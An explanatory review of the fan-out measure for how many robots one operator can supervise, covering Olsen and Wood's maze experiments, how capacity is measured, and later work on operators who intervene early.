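# How well fan-out predicts the number of robots one person can control

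## The fan-out formula and what it predicts

Fan-out is the number of similar, independent robots that one operator can control effectively at the same time. The idea comes from research on human–robot interaction in the early 2000s. It applies to robots that can work alone for a while but still need a person now and then, such as ground robots searching a building or uncrewed aircraft flying between targets. An uncrewed aircraft typically takes at least two people, a pilot and someone to manage the cameras and other sensors, and rescue robots typically take two or more as well, according to *Teams*, a survey text on human–robot interaction. Armed forces would like one operator to control several aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite a Pentagon roadmap that calls for such systems. In an underground search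 contest described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), an account of one team's robots, only one human supervisor per team could interact with the robots once they had gone in, and the potential load on this person grows with the number of robots. Operators who take on too many robots can lower the team's performance, as *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) notes from earlier work.

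Before building a system, designers would like to know how many robots one person can control. Staff are expensive. Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* puts NASA's salary bill for monitoring two Mars rovers at roughly $100,000 a day. Finding the best team size by experiment is slow because it requires many trials at every plausible size, and Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* estimates that each trial of a realistic task takes between 20 minutes and several hours. Even then, the result of a mission shows how well the team did but gives little hint of what to change. Olsen and Goodrich wanted measures that would guide designers toward a better robot or control screen. Their 2003 paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula based on how long a robot can do without its operator and how much attention it then needs.

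### The times that go into the formulas

Suppose a robot searching an office floor stops in front of a pile of chairs. Its operator looks through its camera, sees the chairs, works out a way round and sends it on. This takes 30 seconds, which is the robot's interaction time, the time the operator needs to bring one robot back to acceptable performance. The robot then searches by itself for 120 seconds before it gets stuck again. This is its neglect time, the time it can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold.

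Activity time is how long the robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops or receives another command. If the robot stands still whenever the operator is dealing with it, its activity time equals its neglect time of 120 seconds. If it keeps searching while the operator studies the picture and adjusts the route, some of the 30 seconds of interaction also count as activity, so activity time is longer than neglect time.

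Neglect time depends partly on a threshold the designer chooses. Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls with the time since the operator last paid attention to it, and the neglect time ends when the curve drops below the minimum the designer will accept. Setting a higher minimum gives the same robot a shorter neglect time. Adding obstacles also changes the curve, so the office robot would have a different neglect time in an empty corridor than among overturned furniture.

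*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reports such curves from an experiment in which 40 students steered simulated robots through mazes. The software made each student leave a robot for a set interval, to do sums or run a second robot, while the researchers tracked the neglected robot's performance. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot working through a list of waypoints was still at about 40 percent of its capacity, while robots that took one instruction per junction or followed a joystick were at or near zero. When the researchers tried the waypoint and junction methods on a real robot in a condemned building, the waypoint method lost part of its advantage because the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise. Neglect time therefore depends on the combination of robot, control method and place.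 Designers can measure both times in experiments with a single robot, so they can make a prediction for a team without assembling one.

### One round of visits

Suppose every robot has the same neglect time NT and the same interaction time IT. The operator attends to the first robot and lets it go. From that moment the operator has NT seconds before this robot needs help again, and can spend them on other robots at IT seconds each. NT/IT visits fit into the gap. Adding the first robot gives the total:

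FO = NT/IT + 1

The office robot can be left alone for 120 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention per visit. The operator can therefore visit four other robots during its neglect time, and the formula predicts five robots in total. The operator handles robot A from second 0 to second 30, then B until 60, C until 90, D until 120 and E until 150. Robot A has been alone since second 30, so its neglect time runs out at second 150, when the operator finishes with E.

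A sixth robot would keep the operator busy until second 180, so A and every other robot would stand idle for 30 seconds in each round. Six robots that each search for 120 seconds out of 180 cover as much ground as five that each search for 120 seconds out of 150. Under the formula, robots beyond the predicted number therefore add nothing. When NT/IT is not a whole number, the operator cannot use the fraction. For example, a neglect time of 100 seconds leaves time for only three full visits, so the operator can control four robots.

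The formula is equivalent to (NT + IT)/IT. Its reciprocal, IT/(NT + IT), is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand. For the office robot, this is 30 seconds in 150, or a fifth, so five robots take all of the operator's time. The formula therefore assumes that the operator is busy every second of the mission. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Seventy percent of a 150-second round is 105 seconds, which is enough for only three visits, so five robots may be too many even if the operator makes no mistakes.

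The formula gives nine robots if the designer either halves the interaction time to 15 seconds or doubles the neglect time to 240 seconds, but in practice the two times are linked. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It could run alone for a long time, but the operator might need so long to write the orders that the robot would need more attention overall. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This raises fan-out but makes the search take longer. The formula gives only the number of robots, so a designer who cares about ground covered or victims found has to measure those separately.

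### The version with activity time

Olsen and Wood, writing in 2004, used a shorter formula:

FO = AT/IT

where AT is activity time. They had first tried to measure neglect time by dropping a robot at a random spot and timing it until it stopped, and the figures came out much larger than what happened once people were in charge. Activity time was easier to observe and fitted their data better. They connected the two quantities with

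AT = O × IT + NT

where O is the share of interaction time in which the robot is also active. Dividing through by IT turns their formula into FO = NT/IT + O. When O = 1 this is the earlier formula exactly. When O = 0, because the robot always stops for attention, the prediction is one robot lower. For the office robot the activity time is 150 seconds in the first case and 120 in the second, and the predictions are five and four.

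Olsen and Wood illustrate the range with a car and a factory robot. A car is almost always moving while the driver steers, so O is close to 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. The formula therefore gives a fan-out of about one, which matches the fact that people drive one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing while engineers set it up (O = 0), but after a day of setup it runs for days or months. Its fan-out is so high that a difference of one robot doesn't matter.

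The difference matters for small teams because the two formulas count different things. NT/IT + 1 gives the number of robots in the operator's care, while AT/IT gives the number working at an average moment. In the five-robot round, if the robots stop for attention, one is always standing still while the operator deals with it and the other four search, so the first formula gives five and the second gives four. Anyone who compares a prediction with an experiment has to know which number the experimenters recorded, because here the two differ by a fifth of the team.

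### What the formulas take for granted

The formula requires the robots to be similar and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if one cannot do another's job and if one's performance does not depend on another's. For mixed teams, they replace the single number with a feasibility check of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the others. A lack of independence can help the operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm project, notes that a single command to several robots at once cuts the interaction time per robot and raises fan-out.

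Crandall and colleagues found a subtler failure of the same kind. They used data from one group of 13 people to predict how fast a second group of 24 would finish a search with three robots each. Any robot could collect any target, so in the more complex mazes, with the simpler control methods, people posted robots in different regions, waited for a target to appear nearby, and ignored the rest. These participants finished much sooner than the model predicted.

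Both times also have to be constant. The five-robot schedule has no slack, so if robot C needs 45 seconds instead of 30, the visits to D, E and A will all be late. Mau and Dolan's main objection is that a calculation from averages does not cover the moments when several robots need help at once. The basic formula leaves out wait time. Cummings and Mitchell say it describes a theoretically perfect system, in which the machine responds instantly and the human causes no delay, and their own version adds wait time to the sum.

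The formula also assumes that the measured interaction time includes the time an operator needs to recover a robot's situation after switching to it. Otherwise, the prediction leaves that time out. Interaction time must also stay the same whether the operator has one robot or five, although Olsen and Goodrich themselves expect it to rise with the number of robots.

The last assumption is that the operator always picks the right robot to attend to next. If the robots are identical and the times are constant, a fixed rotation always gives the right choice. Once the times vary, the operator has to judge which robot will need attention soonest, and the formula leaves out the time this takes and any mistakes the operator makes.

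### Bound, forecast or comparison

Given all these assumptions, some researchers read a fan-out of five as an upper bound, meaning that one person can manage at most five of these robots and probably fewer. Crandall and colleagues present the formula this way, and so does *Teams*, which adds that the formula in its present form is only a guideline for designers. Cummings and Mitchell state that even their corrected version gives a limit, not the exact number of vehicles a person could control. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, calls the limit potential fan-out and distinguishes it from the actual fan-out that a team achieves.

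Fan-out can also be read as a point forecast, so that a fan-out of five means one person can control about five robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* comes close to this reading when it introduces fan-out as a way to estimate how many robots an operator can effectively operate. Read this way, the formula can be wrong by being too high or too low. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what operators achieved in their study. That result counts against fan-out as a point forecast, but it is what one would expect of an upper bound.

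However, Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concluded that when task lengths vary or the robots differ, the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the formula predicts, which would make the formula's figure a lower bound rather than an upper one. Her evidence is mathematics and simulation, so it shows what a schedule allows but not what a tired or distracted person would do with it. Both results can be right, because the formula may underestimate how many robots a schedule allows and still overestimate how many a person can control.

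Olsen and Wood want to know whether one design is better than another, and they consider such comparisons enough to measure progress. This is a more modest aim than setting a bound or making a forecast, and the three-robot experiment gives some support for using fan-out this way. Even where Crandall and colleagues mispredicted completion times, their predicted ranking of the team configurations, from best to worst, nearly matched the observed one. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the experiment compared only four configurations at each of three levels of maze complexity.

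The same experiment can therefore contradict one reading of the formula but not another. Suppose the formula predicts five robots with one control screen and nine with another, and operators actually manage three and six. The forecast is wrong for both screens, but the upper bound holds, and a designer who picked the second screen chose correctly. If operators manage six and ten, the upper bound fails, but the second screen is still the better choice. If they manage four and three, the upper bound holds, but the designer has picked the worse screen.

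## How capacity is measured, and the first test of the formula

To check a predicted number of robots, researchers measure the actual number in one of two ways. They can add robots to the team until its results stop improving, or they can give the operator far more robots than anyone could use and count how many are working on average. According to Olsen and Goodrich, the two methods give similar results on different scales, so a best team size of five is not the same finding as an average of five active robots.

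### Adding robots until results stop rising

In the plateau method, the experimenter first chooses a measure of team performance, such as the time it takes to find every target. The operator then does the task with one robot, then two, then three, and so on. Results improve at first because the team covers more ground at once. They level off at the plateau, when the operator has no attention left to give. Adding robots beyond that point may even make results worse, since the extra robots still need attention.

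The method measures whether another robot would help, which is what a designer most wants to know, but it takes many trials. Olsen and Wood imagine experimenters who suspect that the plateau lies between 4 and 12 robots. If eight people each did one 20-minute trial at each of the nine team sizes, they would spend a total of 24 hours at the controls, and they would have to start again for the next version of the control screen. Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for a plateau directly in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. They tested only teams of two, four, six and eight robots, but still needed 12 people to do six sessions each.

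Olsen and Wood reported only counts of active robots from their user studies and did not measure a plateau. Their paper's graph of a curve that rises and levels off only illustrates the idea. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) nevertheless credits their studies with a plateau at about eight robots. It also reports signs that some tasks have no plateau, and for such a task the method gives no number.

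### Counting the robots at work

The active-robot count takes much less work because the operator has a surplus of robots from the start, so nobody has to repeat the task at every team size. The software checks at regular intervals which robots are active, and the experimenter averages the counts over the whole task. Counts of four, six and five, for example, give a measured fan-out of five. This average is the number to compare with AT/IT, not with NT/IT + 1.

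The method needs a rule for deciding when a robot is active. In Olsen and Wood's experiments, a robot stopped when it could make no more progress, so they counted any moving robot as active. This was a reasonable rule because their software let robots move only toward their goals. But the operator chose those goals and could send a robot into an area that another had already searched. A robot can also move quickly toward its target but into a dead end, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. In both cases, the robot counts as active without helping the search.

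Crandall and Cummings make the same objection, that the count doesn't show whether a robot is doing useful work. They add that it depends on the operator having as many robots as he or she could want, since someone who could keep six robots busy but has only four can't score above four. Their own data from smaller teams support this.

A large surplus of robots also has a drawback, because the operator has to look past the ones he or she isn't using. Olsen and Wood accept that this adds to the mental load, so they call the count an estimate of fan-out. They don't think the extra load matters for comparing one control design with another.

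### Searching a maze with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood used the active-robot count for the first test of their formula. They simulated the robots, partly because a real test would have required 15 robots, five of each of three types, all with identical controls. Simulated robots never crash or fall into holes, so people trust them more than real ones. Olsen and Wood expected this extra trust to change the activity times but not affect the formula.

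Their software generated random mazes with a chosen size, density of obstacles and number of targets. The operator's job was to get a robot to touch every target as quickly as possible. Each robot had a goal, shown as a small square, which the operator dragged to a new place on the map. The robot then tried to reach it. The three types had the same controls and differed only in how they dealt with obstacles:

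- The simple robot drove straight toward its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- The bounce robot bounced off obstacles and carried on as long as it could get closer to the goal. It never backed up, so dead ends trapped it.
- The planning robot could see every obstacle within a certain radius and worked out a new shortest path after each movement. It avoided small dead ends but not those larger than its radius.

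In the first trials, paid university students worked alone after about 30 minutes of training and practice with each type of robot. In many of these trials, few robots were active, and Olsen and Wood found two reasons that had little to do with how many robots a person can handle.

One was task saturation, which occurs when the task has no useful work for more robots, even if the operator could handle them. All the robots started in the upper left corner of the maze. In a search, only the edge of the explored area offers new work, and near the corner this edge was too short to occupy many robots. By the time it had grown, people were concentrating on the robots in front and tended to leave the rest where they were. Olsen and Wood solved this by starting the robots at points around the outside of the maze, although they admit that a real search would rarely start this way.

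The experimenters also hid every part of the maze that no robot had visited, so the robots had to survey all of it. When people could see the targets, they only had to plan routes, and a few robots were enough. Olsen and Goodrich give the extreme case of a world with two targets, where a third robot is useless however good the controls are.

Hiding the maze delayed saturation but didn't prevent it. In 18 runs by eight people with planning robots, few robots were active at first, while people were still getting them moving, and the number fell near the end as fewer targets remained. An average over the whole run includes both periods, so it understates how many robots people were running in between.

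Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, later showed that the number of active robots can change considerably even when the operators' ability does not. In their simulation, people searched five buildings for bombs with six robots, either alone or in pairs, and the researchers counted the robots under active control every 30 seconds. People working alone averaged 3.47 robots, and those in pairs 2.19 each. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because two people who share six robots can't average more than three each. But the number per person also fell by more than 35 percent in a second condition with 14 robots. In that condition, people in pairs also answered 42 percent more of the chat questions they were given as a side task, which suggests that they had attention to spare. Whetten and colleagues conclude that the task limited how many robots the pairs controlled.

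The other reason for the low numbers in Olsen and Wood's first trials was poor motivation. Some students just put in the time and collected their money. The videotapes showed people who could easily have done better but weren't seriously trying to be quick. Olsen and Wood therefore turned the trials into races. Eight people sat in one room with identical workstations and identical mazes, and the first three in each race won cash prizes. Fan-out became much higher and varied less. Neither the robots nor the screen had improved, so a low count from an experiment without such incentives may reflect the participants' effort more than their limits.

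### Testing the formula without interaction time

A direct test of FO = AT/IT would require measuring all three quantities. The software could record activity time and the number of active robots, but not interaction time. Before operators touch the mouse, they have to choose a robot, understand its situation and decide what it should do. Olsen and Wood found that entering the command was a minor part of the interaction when several robots were involved, so timing the mouse would miss most of it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an observer cannot tell whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Eye trackers can detect some differences, but they are hard to use in many places where robots are useful.

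Olsen and Wood's solution was to turn the formula around:

IE = AT/FO

Here IE is interaction effort, which stands in for interaction time. They treat it as a unitless number that is useful for comparing two designs but doesn't measure time in seconds.

This makes the formula circular. Suppose the activity time is 10 and the average number of active robots is 2. The effort is then 10 divided by 2, or 5, and dividing 10 by 5 gives back a fan-out of 2. If the operator had kept 8 robots active, the effort would have been 1.25, and the division would have given 8. No single measurement can contradict the formula, because the effort is calculated as whatever value makes the formula true.

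Olsen and Wood avoided this by comparing three types of robot that had the same controls and searched mazes of the same difficulty. If the effort depends on the controls, it should be the same for all three types even though their activity times differ widely. The prediction would have failed if people had kept no more planning robots active than simple ones, because the planning robots' longer activity time would then have produced a much higher effort.

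However, the prediction assumes that the controls alone determine the effort, and Olsen and Wood give reasons to doubt this. They expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has more of them to watch, and to fall with smarter robots, which solve more problems for themselves. In their experiment, people ran more robots when the robots were smarter. The two effects could therefore cancel out and leave the effort constant, even if interaction time depended on both the number of robots and how smart they were.

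Olsen and Goodrich also proposed a way to estimate interaction time that does not involve fan-out. The operator controls one robot while doing a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and the score on this task indicates how much free time the robot leaves. If FT is the free share of the operator's time, then

IT = NT × (1 − FT)/FT

A robot with a neglect time of 120 seconds that leaves the operator free 80 percent of the time would have an interaction time of 120 × 0.2/0.8 = 30 seconds. In practice, an arithmetic score is only a rough guide to free time, and Olsen and Goodrich warn that effort values calculated by different methods are not directly comparable. Olsen and Wood's published test uses only the method based on fan-out.

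### The first two competitions

In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races, for a total of 64 runs. Each person ran two races with simple robots, three with bounce robots and three with planning robots. Each maze had 18 robots, ten targets and an obstacle density of 35 percent. The second competition was identical except that the density was 22 percent.

| Obstacle density | Robot type | Mean fan-out (active robots) | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
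|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Planning | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The effort values differ slightly from the result of dividing the two columns before them, probably because Olsen and Wood calculated the effort for each run and then averaged the results.

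At the higher density, people kept three and a half times as many planning robots active as simple ones, while effort stayed between 2.77 and 3.06. Removing obstacles lengthened activity times and raised fan-out for every robot type, as the formula implies. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort between the types in either competition, which they took as support for the formula.

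The first test is good evidence that one person can keep more robots going when they run longer between commands, but weaker evidence that the effort is constant. With only eight participants, an analysis can easily miss a real difference. In the second competition, the effort was 26 percent higher for the bounce robots than for the planning robots, yet the difference was not significant. The bounce robots' results also fit constant effort poorly across the two competitions. With fewer obstacles, their activity time rose by 45 percent, but the number active rose by only 14 percent. If the effort had stayed the same, the two increases would have matched.

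### Predicting one robot's fan-out from another's

The published tables allow a stricter check, which Olsen and Wood did not carry out. If the effort measured with the simple robots also applies to the other types in the same competition, it can be used to predict their fan-out. For the planning robots at 35 percent density, this gives 14.42/3.06 = 4.7 active robots, against 5.11 measured. The check is stricter because the effort comes from a different robot, so the prediction no longer has to agree with the measurement.

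| Obstacle density | Robot type | Predicted from the simple robot's effort | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Bounce | 2.6 | 2.94 | 13% too low |
| 35% | Planning | 4.7 | 5.11 | 8% too low |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.9 | 3.36 | 17% too high |
| 22% | Planning | 8.4 | 9.09 | 8% too low |

The formula does quite well in this experiment. It extrapolates from fewer than two active robots to nine and is off by less than one. Three of the four predictions underestimate the number of robots people could handle.

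The check is still easier than a designer's task. The activity time of 14.42 comes from the same races as the fan-out of 5.11, when people were already controlling the planning robots with 17 others on the screen. A designer who had tested only the simple robot would have to guess the activity time as well, and any error in that guess would cause an error in the prediction.

### A smaller screen and faster robots

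The third competition repeated the first with a display of 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200. The maze no longer fitted on the screen, so people had to scroll. Olsen and Wood wanted to know whether the effort would show that these controls were worse.

| Robot type | Fan-out, large screen | Fan-out, small screen | Effort, large screen | Effort, small screen | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
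| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Planning | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

The effort rose for all three types, which supports using it to compare control designs. But the simple robots' effort now differed significantly from that of the other two, although the controls were identical. If we repeat the stricter check with the small screen, the simple robots' effort predicts about 3.2 active planning robots, a fifth below the 3.97 measured.

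Olsen and Wood attribute this to how people divided their time between planning and entering commands. With simple robots, an average of 1.12 were active, so the operator was working almost continuously with a single robot, entering one command after another with very little planning. With the other types, people spent more time planning and less time entering commands. Effort combines both activities in one number, so the effect of a change in the screen can depend on how much time people spend on each.

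In the fourth competition, Olsen and Wood returned to the large screen and mazes used in the first, and varied the speed of the robots. This changes a robot's activity time but not its intelligence or controls.

| Robot type | Speed | Mean activity time | Mean fan-out (active robots) | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
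| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

Fan-out fell at every increase in speed. With the fastest simple robots it dropped to 0.89, which means people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. The older formula, NT/IT + 1, cannot give a value below one, because it counts the robot the operator is attending to even if that robot isn't moving.

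The effort was not constant in this competition either. For the simple robots it rose at the highest speed, while for the bounce robots it fell from 3.51 to about 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the fall to people having fewer robots to watch and switch between. Some of the trend depends on the averaging method. Dividing the mean activity time by the mean fan-out gives 3.05, 3.09, 2.92, 2.43 and 2.49 for the five speeds, which removes the difference between the two slowest speeds but not the overall decline.

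This decline matters when extrapolating from a small team to a larger one. The effort measured with the fastest bounce robots predicts 13.54/2.53 = 5.4 active robots at the slowest speed, a fifth more than the 4.44 people managed. In the first competition, extrapolating from simple to planning robots gave a number that was too low. The planning robots handled more of the planning themselves, whereas the slow bounce robots were no smarter than the fast ones and people had more of them to look after. This fits Olsen and Wood's view that larger numbers raise interaction time and smarter robots lower it, although the experiment did not separate the two effects.

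### How often people gave commands

Interaction effort is the average time from one command to the next. Suppose an operator gives 20 commands a minute and each keeps a robot active for 15 seconds. The commands produce 300 seconds of robot activity in every 60 seconds, so five robots are active on average. Interaction effort is then 15/5 = 3 seconds, which matches the average interval between commands, 60/20 = 3 seconds.

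The two numbers agree because of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, describe it as follows: the average number of items in a service system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) gives a geometric argument for the law that makes no assumption about how the times vary. In the maze, the items are active robots, each command is an arrival and the time in the system is the activity time. Dividing activity time by the average number of active robots therefore gives the average time between commands, apart from small differences due to sampling and averaging.

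If Olsen and Wood's activity times are in seconds, people in their first competition gave a command about every three seconds with all three types of robot. This result wasn't guaranteed, since people could have slowed down when the robots became smarter. It also explains why the stricter check worked as well as it did, because that check assumes people command planning robots as often as simple ones, and in these races they nearly did.

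The gap between commands can include idle time as well as interaction time. An operator who needs two seconds for each interaction and then does nothing for one second has an effort of 3, and so does an operator who needs all three seconds. The formula treats them alike because it assumes that the operator is always busy. This may be close to the truth when people are competing for cash. The students who didn't try hard would have shown a higher effort with the same controls, and so would people who had run out of useful places to send their robots. A comparison between two screens is fair only if the participants are equally motivated and the task gives them equal amounts of work.

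Activity time also depends on the operator, because a new command ends it. Perkins raises this kind of objection to the older fan-out models, arguing that their variables mix what the robot can do with how people behave.

Researchers still use the ratio of activity time to interaction time, and *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the way they estimate the largest number of drones one person can control. Olsen and Wood's method can't supply the interaction time needed to forecast a new system's fan-out, because calculating it requires a count of active robots, and a designer who has that count has already measured the fan-out. The designer needs an interaction time from another source, such as a trial with a single drone or a similar control screen.

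## Why operators step in before a robot needs them

A designer can measure neglect time by timing a robot with nobody in charge of it. The formula then assumes that a real operator will leave the robot alone for just as long. Suppose the office robot's operator doesn't quite trust it and comes back after 90 seconds instead of 120. The operator now has time for only three other visits, and 90/30 + 1 gives four robots instead of five, even though the robot and the control screen haven't changed.

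### Timing a robot with nobody in charge

Olsen and Wood first timed their maze robots by starting each run from a random place with a random goal and stopping the clock when the robot arrived or made no more progress. Smarter robots had longer times, so the method ranked the three types of robot sensibly, but the times were too long to fit the fan-out formula.

Olsen and Wood reviewed videotapes of people controlling the robots and traced the error to three causes. One was that people anticipated problems. A robot heading into a dead end keeps moving until it gets stuck, and a random run counts all of that time, but people regularly noticed the dead end and redirected the robot before it got there.

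People also often didn't trust a robot to work out small problems by itself, so they gave it nearby goals that they believed it could reach. A robot with a nearby goal stops when it arrives, even if it could have gone much further. If the office robot's operator sends it on a 90-second errand, it will need a new command after 90 seconds. Operators may send real robots on even shorter errands, because people trust them less than simulated ones.

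The third cause was that Olsen and Wood had no good measure of how much of a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention. In their example, a robot measures distance badly, so its operator may watch it all the way to make sure it doesn't overshoot. The robot is moving by itself, but the operator isn't free to help another one. Suppose the office robot's operator watches it for the first 20 of its 120 seconds, to check that it gets past the chairs. The robot then takes up 50 seconds of each 150-second round instead of 30, so one person can control only three robots.

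People also watch robots that aren't in trouble. In an experiment in *Attune* (2026), 12 people monitored pairs of robots on video in a living room, a kitchen or a hallway. The robot they weren't watching drew their attention most reliably when it was carrying out a task or handling something precisely. Each person saw a different pair of videos, so differences between individuals mean little, and the experiment measured where people looked, not whether they would have stepped in. Still, an operator who looks at a robot because it is doing something delicate gives it attention that the formula assigns to another robot.

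Olsen and Wood instead used activity time, which ends when the operator gives a new command or the robot reaches its goal, so it accounts for early redirection and short errands. The one advantage of the random runs was that a designer could do them before any operator had used the system.

### What an early visit costs

Coming back early can be the right decision because neglect time is an average. If a robot runs for 60, 120 or 180 seconds equally often, its neglect time is 120 seconds, but an operator who always returns after 120 seconds will find it stuck a third of the time, after it has stood idle for a minute. An operator who always returns after 60 seconds will never find it stuck, but can control only 60/30 + 1 = 3 robots.

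An early visit may also be shorter, because turning a robot away from a dead end probably takes less time than getting it out of one. If a visit after 90 seconds takes 15 seconds instead of 30, the formula gives 90/15 + 1 = 7 robots, more than the original five. The operator can still control five as long as the early visits take no more than 22.5 seconds each. Whether early intervention lowers fan-out therefore depends on how much interaction time it saves, which the random runs could not show.

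A team of four robots may get as much done as a team of five. In the original round, only four of the five robots are searching at any moment. If the operator visits a robot after 90 seconds, it still has 30 seconds of its route left. If it keeps searching while the operator works out the next route, it never has to stop, so all four robots are always searching. If it halts as soon as the operator turns to it, an average of only three are searching, and the team loses a quarter of its output.

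Operators may also come back early because they have time. Two office robots take up only 60 seconds of a 150-second round, so their operator can check on them often without making either robot wait. A designer who saw this operator return to each robot after 90 seconds would predict a limit of four robots. But neglect times may lengthen as the team grows, so with five robots the same person might leave each one alone for the full 120 seconds. Early returns lower the number of robots one person can control only if the operator still returns early when other robots need help.

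### What the robot can do and what the operator expects

Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. Because neglect time also depends on the operator, Perkins and colleagues replace it in *Fan-Out Revisited* with two times, how long the robot can operate on its own and how long a person estimates it can. For the office robot, these would be 120 and 90 seconds. The first time sets the upper bound, or potential fan-out, and the fan-out that people achieve depends on both times.

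In their study, this model was more accurate than the two most common older ones, which overestimated how many robots one person could control. The model also implies that the shortfall grows as the operator's estimate of the robot's ability gets further from its real ability.

Making a robot more autonomous may therefore not let one person control more of them. Suppose engineers improve the office robot so that it can search for 240 seconds without help. The older formula predicts 240/30 + 1 = 9 robots. If operators still come back after 90 seconds, they can still control only four, and the overprediction has grown from one robot to five. Perkins concludes from three experiments that the number of robots a person can control depends both on the robots' autonomy and on how well the operator's attention matches their abilities. Operators' habits can change with the robot, though. In Olsen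 and Wood's races, people did keep more of the smarter robots going.

An operator can also overestimate how long a robot can work alone. Suppose the office robot's operator believes it can work for 150 seconds and returns only then. Putting 150 into the older formula gives six robots. But each robot still stops after 120 seconds and stands idle until the operator returns, so the six get no more done than five visited on time.

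The older formula's prediction has no upper limit in such a case, because it rises with the time entered. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), tested the new model in a different task, with uncertainty from the surroundings, the robots' behavior and their interactions with people. The new model was again more accurate than two older ones. Once the researchers calibrated for measurement error, it was also bounded, unlike the older models.

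### Measuring the operator's estimate

To use the new model, researchers need both the operator's estimate and how long the robot could have kept working if nobody had interrupted it. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games that record both. The games imitate an escape room, where a team has to find clues and open locks before time runs out.

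In the first game, a player sends robots across a map to fetch keys and open locks. One robot can't finish in time, so the player has to leave it and work with others. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work by itself. The player can't watch the robot afterwards, and the main map shows only its projected path and a countdown, both based on that estimate. The robots travel in straight lines at a known speed, so the researchers can calculate how long each one could have worked by itself. The software also records the number of active robots every second, which gives a measured fan-out to compare with the models' predictions.

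Because players can't watch a robot after leaving it, the researchers can separate interaction from neglect much more cleanly than Olsen and Wood could. The game does this by removing some of the reasons people have for stepping in. There are no obstacles, so players can't spot a dead end ahead and redirect the robot. The countdown also prompts players to return when their own estimate runs out, and operators of real robots may not have such a prompt.

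The second game adds walls, traffic and a list of tasks for each robot, which make the calculation harder. When a player interrupts a robot, the researchers add the time it has already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its projected path. A robot interrupted after 90 seconds with 30 seconds of path left would have a self-sufficient time of 120 seconds. This assumes that it would have kept to its route. In heavy traffic, it might have been blocked or needed a detour, and Perkins and colleagues warn that the estimate may then need calibration. In some trials, robots also send messages, for instance to report that they have no task or can't follow their path, and an operator who can count on these messages has less reason to check early.

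In the same paper, Perkins and colleagues question the idea that operators visit robots only when the robots need help. They want the operator to be responsible for the mission's goals, work out a strategy and redirect the team as information comes in. They reviewed 17 earlier experimental setups and found only three in which the operator was a "help desk" for robots that got stuck. In the other 14, the operator assigned tasks, and in some of those also planned the mission.

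The formula assumes that the operator visits each robot only when it needs help. If robot A finds signs that people are trapped on the second floor, however, the operator has a good reason to redirect robot B after 90 seconds, even knowing that B could search the first floor for another 30. A more accurate estimate of B's ability would not prevent this visit. Perkins's later description of the human side as an "attentional strategy" covers such a case better than an estimate does, because it can include reasons for returning that are unrelated to trust.

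### Counting visits the robot did not need

Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues in Singapore had earlier tried to correct the prediction by counting the operator's mistakes. In *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (2009), they extended the neglect tolerance model, which is the round of visits behind the fan-out formula. They point out that the model ignores false alarms, in which the operator attends to a robot that doesn't need it. Their version includes these unnecessary visits, called false positives, and also false negatives, where the operator fails to recognize that a robot needs attention. They call the extra burden false alarm demand.

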